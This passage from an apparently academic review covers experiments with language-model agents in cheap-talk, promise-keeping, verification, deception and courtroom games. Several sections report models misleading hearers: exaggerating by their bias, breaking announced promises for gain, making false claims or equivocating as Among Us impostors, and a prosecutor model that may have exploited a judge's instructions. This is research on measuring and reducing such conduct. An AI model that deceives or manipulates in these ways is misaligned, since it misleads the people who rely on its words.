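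In the tests, 15 language models played the Director, always with GPT-4o-mini as the Builder. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini graded the Directors' private reasoning and public messages.

| Average score, from 0 to 1 | Proprietary models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Private reasoning about the blocks | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Public messages | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Progress on the structure | 0.39 | 0.53 |

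The models with better individual scores made less progress as teams. Gemini 3 Flash did best overall, at 0.68, but Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, reached 0.63 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 0.29. The weaker teams wasted turns removing blocks unnecessarily, and differences in these removals accounted for 61% of the variation in progress among the models. Nath and colleagues suggest that a Director that concentrates on what only it can see finds more to correct, and so requests more removals. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on correlations across 15 models.

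The program also helped the Builder by showing it up to five correct moves each turn, so the Directors' messages only had to point to one of them. None of the Directors used the formula. The designers prompted them to think privately and then write a message, but did not make them generate several candidates or simulate the Builder. The results therefore show how far these models fell short of the ideal team, but not whether an explicit model of the joint hearer would have helped.

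### Conversations judged by a third party

*Conversation Games and a Strategic View of the Turing Test* (Aryan, 2025) studies conversations in which a third party decides who wins. In the paper's verdict games, two players take turns adding to a conversation. After each round, a judge reads the whole conversation and either returns one of two verdicts or lets the players continue, up to a fixed number of rounds. The judge follows a set rule and doesn't reason about the players' motives.

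In the Turing test, an interrogator questions a witness who may be a person or a machine. In Aryan's version, the interrogator is an AI-detection program. It gets 1 if its verdict is right, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if it gives none. The witness loses 1 if the verdict is "machine" and otherwise gains 1. A correct verdict therefore gives both the interrogator and a human witness their highest payoff, while a machine witness gains only if the interrogator fails to identify it.

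A verdict game limits both the number of rounds and the length of each utterance, unlike message exchange games, which can go on forever. It is therefore finite and must have an equilibrium. In Aryan's courtroom version, where the players have no private information that affects their payoffs, a computer could in principle find the equilibrium by working backwards from the last round. In practice it can't, because even with only 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^143 strings of 100 characters.

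Aryan tried a rough approximation with GPT-4o as prosecutor, defendant and judge in an invented case. One version of the prosecutor asked the first question it generated. The other simulated ten possible continuations and chose the question most likely to convince the judge. The second version won 64 of 100 trials, and the first won 27. The judge's instructions told it to lean towards guilt if the defendant was vague about witnesses who had seen him, so the second version may have won by finding questions that exploited this instruction.

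An equilibrium in such a game shows how to get a verdict from a particular judge, but not that the verdict is right. In the courtroom version, neither player's payoff depends on whether the defendant is guilty. Similarly, a machine that passes this Turing test has only shown that it can get past one detector.

### Which difficulties have a partial remedy?

Sampling gives an agent candidate utterances that nobody had to list in advance, as do programs that generate alternatives for theories of implicature. But the agent can choose only from what it samples. A hundred sampled captions were enough to tell two cartoon scenes apart, but in an interrogation the best move may be an abrupt change of subject, which might never appear among the most likely replies. Aryan suggests that players first choose a strategy, such as pressing for details, and then consider only utterances that fit it.

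An agent may also not know what the other party wants. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) describes a hearer that learns this over several turns. For example, a customer who asks for "the early flight" identifies a flight and also reveals a preference about departure times. A model that used both kinds of information did better than models that used only one. The model assumes that customers ask for the flight they like best, so it wouldn't help much with someone hiding their motives.

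The hearer may not update beliefs by Bayes' rule either. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, trained language models to act as courts with various biases, using evidence from historical London trials. In one of the rules they use, a hearer's belief is

H(t | m) ∝ P(t)^a × P(m | t)^b

and a Bayesian has a and b both equal to 1. Suppose a court gives guilt a prior probability of 0.2 and then hears evidence that is four times as likely if the defendant is guilty. A Bayesian court moves to 0.5, but one that gives evidence too little weight, with b at 0.5, moves only to 0.33. Small models that trained as prosecutors against a mixture of such courts shifted beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than those that had met only Bayesian ones. The courts in these tests were simulations too, so it isn't clear how much the training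 would help with real people.

The computation needed to reason about other minds grows quickly. Gmytrasiewicz calculates that an agent considering M possible models of its partner at each of l levels has to solve M^l planning problems, or a thousand for ten models and three levels. Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for literal POMDP in Communicative IPOMDPs*, reduce the work of updating beliefs by tracking a sample of possibilities instead of all of them. Most working systems avoid the problem by reasoning only one step ahead, which may be enough if their hearers take words fairly literally.

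RSA assumes that speaker and hearer start from the same priors and word meanings, but two agents that have just met may share neither. The speaker in *Continual adaptation for efficient machine communication* (2019) learns about its partner as they talk. It begins with four similar pictures that it would give the same caption. When the partner picks the right one, the speaker infers that the partner thinks the caption fits that picture but not the other three, and it gradually uses more distinctive descriptions. This requires feedback after each attempt and a partner who keeps using words the same way.

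For longer conversations, an agent can look ahead. *Planning, Inference and Pragmatics in Sequential Language Games* (2018) describes players who each have part of the information needed to solve a puzzle. Before speaking, a player estimates how the rest of the game would go after each possible move, averaging over what the partner might know. This is hard to do when players can say any sentence, because an agent that considers 100 candidates per turn and looks five turns ahead faces ten billion possible conversations.

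### Designing an agent, predicting it and interpreting it

A model can be useful for designing an agent even if it doesn't describe how hearers think. Andreas and Klein's program plans its descriptions for a literal hearer, and people chose the right scene from them 81% of the time. A literal hearer told about an owl in a tree would also choose the right scene, so this result isn't evidence that people reason about speakers.

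Predicting an agent is harder because the model has to match what the agent actually does. Gmytrasiewicz's agents predict what their partners will do by assuming that the partners choose rationally. Those predictions may fail if the partner is a language model that behaves differently. Nath and colleagues found that the Directors they tested didn't speak as the best team strategy would require.

Researchers can also interpret an agent by fitting a model to what it has already said. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) does this with a model of polite speech, in which someone giving feedback weighs being informative against being kind and making a good impression. Researchers can use the estimated weights to compare language models that differ in their training. Like α in experiments with people, these weights summarize a pattern of choices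 without showing how the system arrives at them. Nguyen shows that a good fit can mean little, because any language model has the same most likely utterance as a bounded pragmatic speaker that uses this language model as both its base speaker and its hearer. This is because squaring a set of probabilities doesn't change which is largest. The description would therefore fit even a language model with no separate representation of a hearer.

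## How do language-model agents communicate when interests differ?

Researchers have tested the theories of cheap talk, disclosure and deception on language models by giving a model a payoff and letting it write the messages. Newer models have replaced most of those studied below, so the exact rates may have changed.

### Biased advisers

Hasani Balyani and colleagues put language models in the position of Crawford and Sobel's job applicant. The speaker learned a number between 0 and 1 and sent one short message to the hearer, who tried to match the number. As before, the speaker wanted the hearer to choose a number higher than the true one by the bias b. Eight models sent 39,569 messages. Four were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3. The other four were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite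 and Llama 3.3 70B.

In equilibrium, a biased speaker reveals only which interval the number lies in. But the models usually added the bias, b, to the true number and sent the result. For example, they sent "0.62" when the number was 0.5 and b was 0.12. The table shows how much of the hearer's uncertainty the messages removed, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none.

| Bias | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
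|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | exact number | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The messages became less informative as the bias grew, in line with Crawford and Sobel's broad prediction. But they still conveyed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium allows, and people overcommunicate in such games too. These figures leave out Llama 3.3, which broke the format rules in 16% of its messages.

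### Honesty, habit or poor strategy?

The models added the bias to the true number even when the prompt stressed honest communication, and telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. It is less clear whether they lied, because most of the messages were bare numbers. "0.62" is false as a report of the true number, but it could also be a suggestion about what to choose.

Adding the bias wasn't a poor strategy in this experiment either. The hearer was a statistical program that estimated the true number from a record of the model's messages, so it learned to subtract the bias. With b at 0.12, a speaker who reveals everything to such a hearer loses only 0.014 on average, compared with 0.050 in equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel's applicant could get the better result only by committing herself in advance, but here the hearer adjusted to the speaker's whole pattern of messages,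 which had the same effect as commitment. The speaker would have done even better with a hearer that took "0.62" at face value, since that hearer would have chosen exactly what the speaker wanted.

However, the models had no information about how the hearer would interpret their messages, so these payoffs don't explain their choice. They behaved like the level-1 speaker in Cai and Wang's account, who expects the hearer to believe her. A model could do the same without considering the hearer, by identifying its preferred outcome and sending that. The experiment can't show whether the models did this or guessed that the hearer would trust them.

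When the models were also told how many intervals the equilibrium has, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval at least 84% of the time at every level of bias, and GPT-5.5 did so at least 65% of the time. The rates for the other two reasoning models ranged from 20% to 64%, while the four ordinary models almost never stated one. The hint made the speaker worse off in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias, as the payoffs above would suggest.

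The researchers tested whether the models were calculating the intervals or just following instructions by giving them a number of intervals that was too high by two, for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash still stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2%, and GPT-5.5 tended to send labels such as "Interval 9". Gemini may have recalled the solution instead of deriving it, because the formula for this game is standard and was probably in its training data.

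The hint also revealed a flaw in the hearer program, which read "Interval 7" as the number 7. This made GPT-5.5 seem to convey only 0.17 of the available information when b was 0.01. After the researchers corrected the program, the figure was 0.54, almost exactly the equilibrium value.

### Do agents keep their promises?

In a game where everyone acts once, a promise is cheap talk. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether nine language models would stick to the actions they announced in six such games, with groups of three to five players. In one game, each player has 5 tokens and can contribute to a shared fund, and the players split 1.5 times the total contribution equally. If all three players in a group contribute everything, each ends up with 7.5. If one of them keeps all 5 tokens, that player gets 10 and the other two get 5 each.

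A player earns more by keeping the tokens, whatever the others do. A promise to contribute therefore isn't credible, and a player who cares only about their own payoff should break it. In other games, a player can gain by breaking a promise without hurting anybody, as when two players have promised to do a chore that needs only one and one of them drops out.

The models departed from their announced action in 56.6% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash did so most often (68%) and Qwen3-30B least often (29%). Shi and colleagues sorted these departures by their effects, assuming that all the other agents took their announced actions. They then calculated how often the models made each kind of departure when it was available.

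| Effect of breaking the promise | How often models did it when they could |
|---|---|
| The agent gains and the group doesn't lose | 73% |
| The agent gains and the group loses | 38% |
| The agent doesn't gain but the group does | 28% |
| Neither gains | 19% |

So the models broke promises more readily when it did no harm. But the 38% doesn't mean they showed restraint the rest of the time, because some of those situations also offered a more attractive way to break the promise. Similarly, an agent in the last row may have been gambling that other players would break their promises too.

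The experimenters assigned these promises. They chose an action, told the model that it had publicly announced that action, and asked for a decision that would maximise its outcome. Shi and colleagues think that models willing to break assigned promises would probably break their own as well. That isn't obvious, since a model that writes a promise may do so because it already intends to keep it. The experiment shows that an announcement alone often isn't enough to make a model take the announced action when it is told to maximise its payoff.

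GPT-5.1 also rated the explanations that accompanied 20,428 broken promises. For most models, most explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise, and often didn't mention the announcement. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model could have considered the announcement without mentioning it.

### Why can cheap talk still help?

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, cheap talk had a large effect. Pairs of small open-weight models played ten rounds of one of four games. In the version with communication, each agent sent one non-binding sentence before every round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that agent gets 0 and the other gets 5.

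The agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. With messages, they also earned 0.4 to 1.0 more per round on average, mostly because they settled more often on the action that is best for both if both take it.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the high rate of broken promises, because the experiments measured different things. In this one, the models wrote their own messages, met the same partner ten times and could react to what that partner had done. The researchers recorded whether an agent repeated its last action, not whether it did what it had said, so an agent that announced cooperation and defected in every round would have counted as perfectly stable.

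The effect also depended on the odd way two of the four models played without messages. Qwen 2.5 7B changed its action in 94% of rounds and Granite 3.3 8B in 92%. They alternated like this even in Harmony, where one action is better whatever the partner does. The researchers suggest that the models may simply have tended not to repeat their most recent output. Messages reduced switching by 83 percentage points in Qwen and 74 in Granite, but by only 15 in Gemma 2 9B and 8 in Falcon 3 7B. For Gemma and Falcon, messages increased switching in a few versions of the games, all presented as social or team situations.

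If cheap talk works as the theories describe, what the partner says should matter. The researchers tested this by replaying recorded games and replacing the latest message. In Qwen, the partner's real message reduced the expected rate of switching by 13 percentage points, compared with 7 for irrelevant text. In Falcon, the two had about the same effect, and in Granite the irrelevant text had a slightly larger one. However, irrelevant text increased switching in all four models when the prompt presented it as the partner's message. The models therefore responded to who had supposedly written the text as well as to what it said.

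The experiment compared messages that stressed mutual benefit with messages that stressed the sender's own interest. Which kind made Gemma and Granite more likely to switch actions depended on the partner's last action. This resembles how a hearer compares a speaker's words with their deeds, but the experiment measured only changes in action, not what the models inferred.

### What changes when hearers can check?

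Real hearers can often verify part of what they hear, though checking takes time or effort. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) introduces a game called MixTalk that falls between cheap talk and disclosure. The speaker knows 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and chooses which to mention. Half of the facts are checkable, but the hearer can check only a few before estimating all the facts. Making a claim lowers the speaker's payoff, and a speaker caught in a false claim is penalized.

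Five language models played both roles against one another. A hearer's payoff is roughly its accuracy minus a penalty for the checks it makes. The figures below are averages over the two game sizes.

| Model | Payoff as speaker | Accuracy as hearer | Cost of checks | Payoff as hearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
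| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.89 | −0.09 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that the better a model is as a speaker, the worse it tends to be as a hearer. This fits the first four models but not GPT-4.1-mini, which did badly at both. The hearers were about equally accurate and differed mainly in how much they spent on checking, so a low payoff as a hearer reflected wasteful checking more than gullibility. When the researchers told Grok which claims the most successful hearers had tended to check, and how much they had spent, its checking costs in the larger game fell by 19%.

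Speakers gained little from making false claims. GPT-4.1-mini made none and averaged 0.46, while Kimi made many and averaged 0.52. Kimi did best in the smaller game, but in the larger one hearers caught more of its false claims and Grok overtook it.

Two further versions of the game, with Grok as speaker and GPT-5-mini as hearer, tested the effect of verification alone. When claims were free and the hearer couldn't check anything, Grok made many more false claims. When the hearer automatically learned the truth about any fact Grok mentioned, Grok nearly stopped making false claims but left out more of the unfavourable facts. The hearer was most accurate with full verification and least accurate with none. Theories of cheap talk and disclosure predict this pattern, but the result comes from a single pair of models.

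Complete unravelling would also require hearers to assume the worst about whatever the speaker leaves out. In the larger game, speakers omitted at least half of the facts, weighted by importance, but Kimi, Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini estimated the missing values at almost exactly their usual average. Many people in Jin and colleagues' experiment weren't sceptical enough of silence either. Some trust was reasonable in MixTalk, because a speaker might omit a good fact to avoid the cost of claiming it. But when a speaker has chosen what to mention, the average is probably too high an estimate of what they left out.

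### Measuring what the hearer ends up believing

A count of false statements misses most of these omissions. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, propose a measure of deception called belief misalignment, which records how far a conversation moves the hearer away from the truth. If the speaker makes n remarks, it is

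(1/n) × (Σ |φᵢ − bᵢ′| − Σ |φᵢ − bᵢ|)

Here φᵢ is 1 if fact i is true and 0 if it is false. The hearer's confidence in that fact is bᵢ before the conversation and bᵢ′ afterwards.

Suppose a house has no garage, but a buyer thinks there is an even chance that it has one. The seller truthfully says that the neighbours all keep two cars, and the buyer's confidence in a garage rises to 0.8. The buyer's error has grown from 0.5 to 0.8, so this true remark scores 0.3.

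If the seller had changed the subject and left the buyer's belief at 0.5, the score would have been zero, so the measure detects an omission only if the hearer draws a wrong conclusion from it. Sobel's definition is stricter because it compares the buyer's belief with the belief another answer would have produced. Saying "There is no garage" would have removed the doubt, so changing the subject could also be deceptive by his definition.

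Abdulhai and colleagues simulated conversations in which a language model tried to sell a house, give nutrition advice, raise money for charity or divide items with another agent. Another language model judged what the hearer believed. Twenty people rated how deceptive the speaker was in 60 of the conversations. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for the number of falsehoods. The correlation was 0.74 for a measure of how much the hearer's beliefs changed in either direction, and with only 60 conversations, belief misalignment's advantage over that measure is uncertain.

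The eight models were already fairly old, among them GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and several versions of Llama 3.1. A judge model classified about 26% of the speakers' remarks as deceptive even when the speakers had no instructions to deceive. Training to follow instructions had mixed effects. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, it raised belief misalignment (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.20 to 0.67 when the model was selling a house but lowered it from 0.52 to 0.33 when the model was giving nutrition advice.

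The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the smaller Llama model to sell houses with as little belief misalignment as possible.

| Model selling the house | Belief misalignment | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Standard instruction-trained model | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Supervised training on filtered conversations | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Reinforcement learning against misalignment | 0.11 | 0.40 |

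Reinforcement learning reduced misalignment by 78% compared with the standard instruction-trained model, but the task reward fell by about a quarter. Supervised training reduced it less, but with almost no loss of reward. Telling a large Llama model to be truthful didn't help, since it still scored 0.75.

Like the penalty for deceiving in Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, this training penalises false beliefs instead of false statements. A simulation's designer can apply such a penalty more easily than a court can, because the designer knows the facts and can estimate the simulated hearer's beliefs. But that hearer was trusting. Hasani Balyani and colleagues' advisers would mislead a trusting hearer by the full bias, but a hearer who allowed for exaggeration might not be misled at all. The researchers who trained the model also didn't test whether it misled people less.

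### Vague answers in Among Us

In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-based games of Among Us to study what form deception takes. All the players were copies of Llama 3.2. In the game, a few impostors try to eliminate the rest of the crew without being discovered. Between killings, the players meet to discuss whom they suspect and vote on whom to eject.

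Another language model, Gemini, classified 91.2% of the deceptive remarks as equivocation (vague or noncommittal language) and only 2.2% as false statements. It classified 0.7% as concealment and could not classify the remaining 6%. In a typical equivocation, the speaker admitted being near the scene but claimed not to have really seen what happened.

The preference for vagueness fits the idea that speakers with something to hide choose words they can later deny. But vagueness didn't clearly help them, as none of the types predicted who won. Milkowski and Weninger also found more equivocation in games with more ejections, and suggest that impostors become more evasive under pressure. Another explanation is that games with more ejections have more meetings, which give everyone more chances to speak.

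The results look different from those of MixTalk, in which several models often made false claims. The speaker in MixTalk presented a list of specific facts and could gain by exaggerating them, whereas almost all the remarks in Among Us were suggestions about what the group should do next, which rarely contain claims that can be checked. The low figure for concealment may also come from the method, because an impostor who doesn't mention a killing may leave no remark for Gemini to classify. All the players used Llama 3.2, so the vagueness may be specific to that model.

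### Can models tell whose side an answer helps?

An agent also needs to understand others' strategic language. Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026) tested this in *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, using cross-examinations from three American trials, including O.J. Simpson's. They adapted the jury from message exchange games into a scoring method that people can apply to real transcripts. Three annotators judged how each answer affected the witness's side, across about 800 turns of conversation.

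| Effect of the answer | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Helps the witness's side | 1 | 0 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0 |
| Doesn't address the question | 0 | 0.5 |
| Harms the witness's side | 0 | 1 |

Each time a helpful answer breaks Grice's maxims of relevance, manner or quality, the witness incurs a loss equal to the answer's gain. When an answer is harmful, a violation reduces the damage because the witness has avoided a plain admission. A witness who contradicts earlier testimony also incurs a loss equal to everything gained so far.

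By this method, Bronston's remark about his company's account would gain him 1 point because it implied a denial, but lose him 1 point if an annotator thought it irrelevant to the question. A plain "no" would have gained 1 point and lost none. The scores reflect how an answer sounds at the time and leave out the risk of a later perjury charge.

The annotators agreed fairly well about gains and losses but much less about who was winning. Even so, the gains and losses they assigned predicted their own judgments of who was winning 75% of the time.

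Zheng and colleagues gave the same task to six ordinary language models and a reasoning version of each. The models agreed with people about whether an answer was relevant (0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement) and whether it seemed truthful (0.93), partly because most answers broke no maxim. They did much worse at judging whether an answer helped or harmed the witness, with an average agreement with people of 0.14, compared with 0.59 among the annotators.

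In one example, a flight attendant accused of falsifying an incident report replied that, to her knowledge, a colleague had once "corrected" a report. The reply helps her by implying that she hadn't falsified one herself. GPT-4o detected that she had broken a conversational maxim by deflecting the question, but it missed what she gained by doing so and classified the answer as harmful to her.

In Zheng and colleagues' courtroom study, larger models agreed with people more, but reasoning models often did worse than their ordinary counterparts. The study found that their reasoning added unnecessary complexity and confusion. In Hasani Balyani and colleagues' experiment, however, only reasoning models could state the equilibrium intervals. That task had explicit payoffs and an exact solution that a model could calculate or recall. Judging testimony has no such solution, because the model must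 predict how other people will react to an answer. The reasoning models in the courtroom study were also older, and several were small models that had learned to reason by imitating a larger one, so it is unclear whether reasoning itself or their training made them worse.
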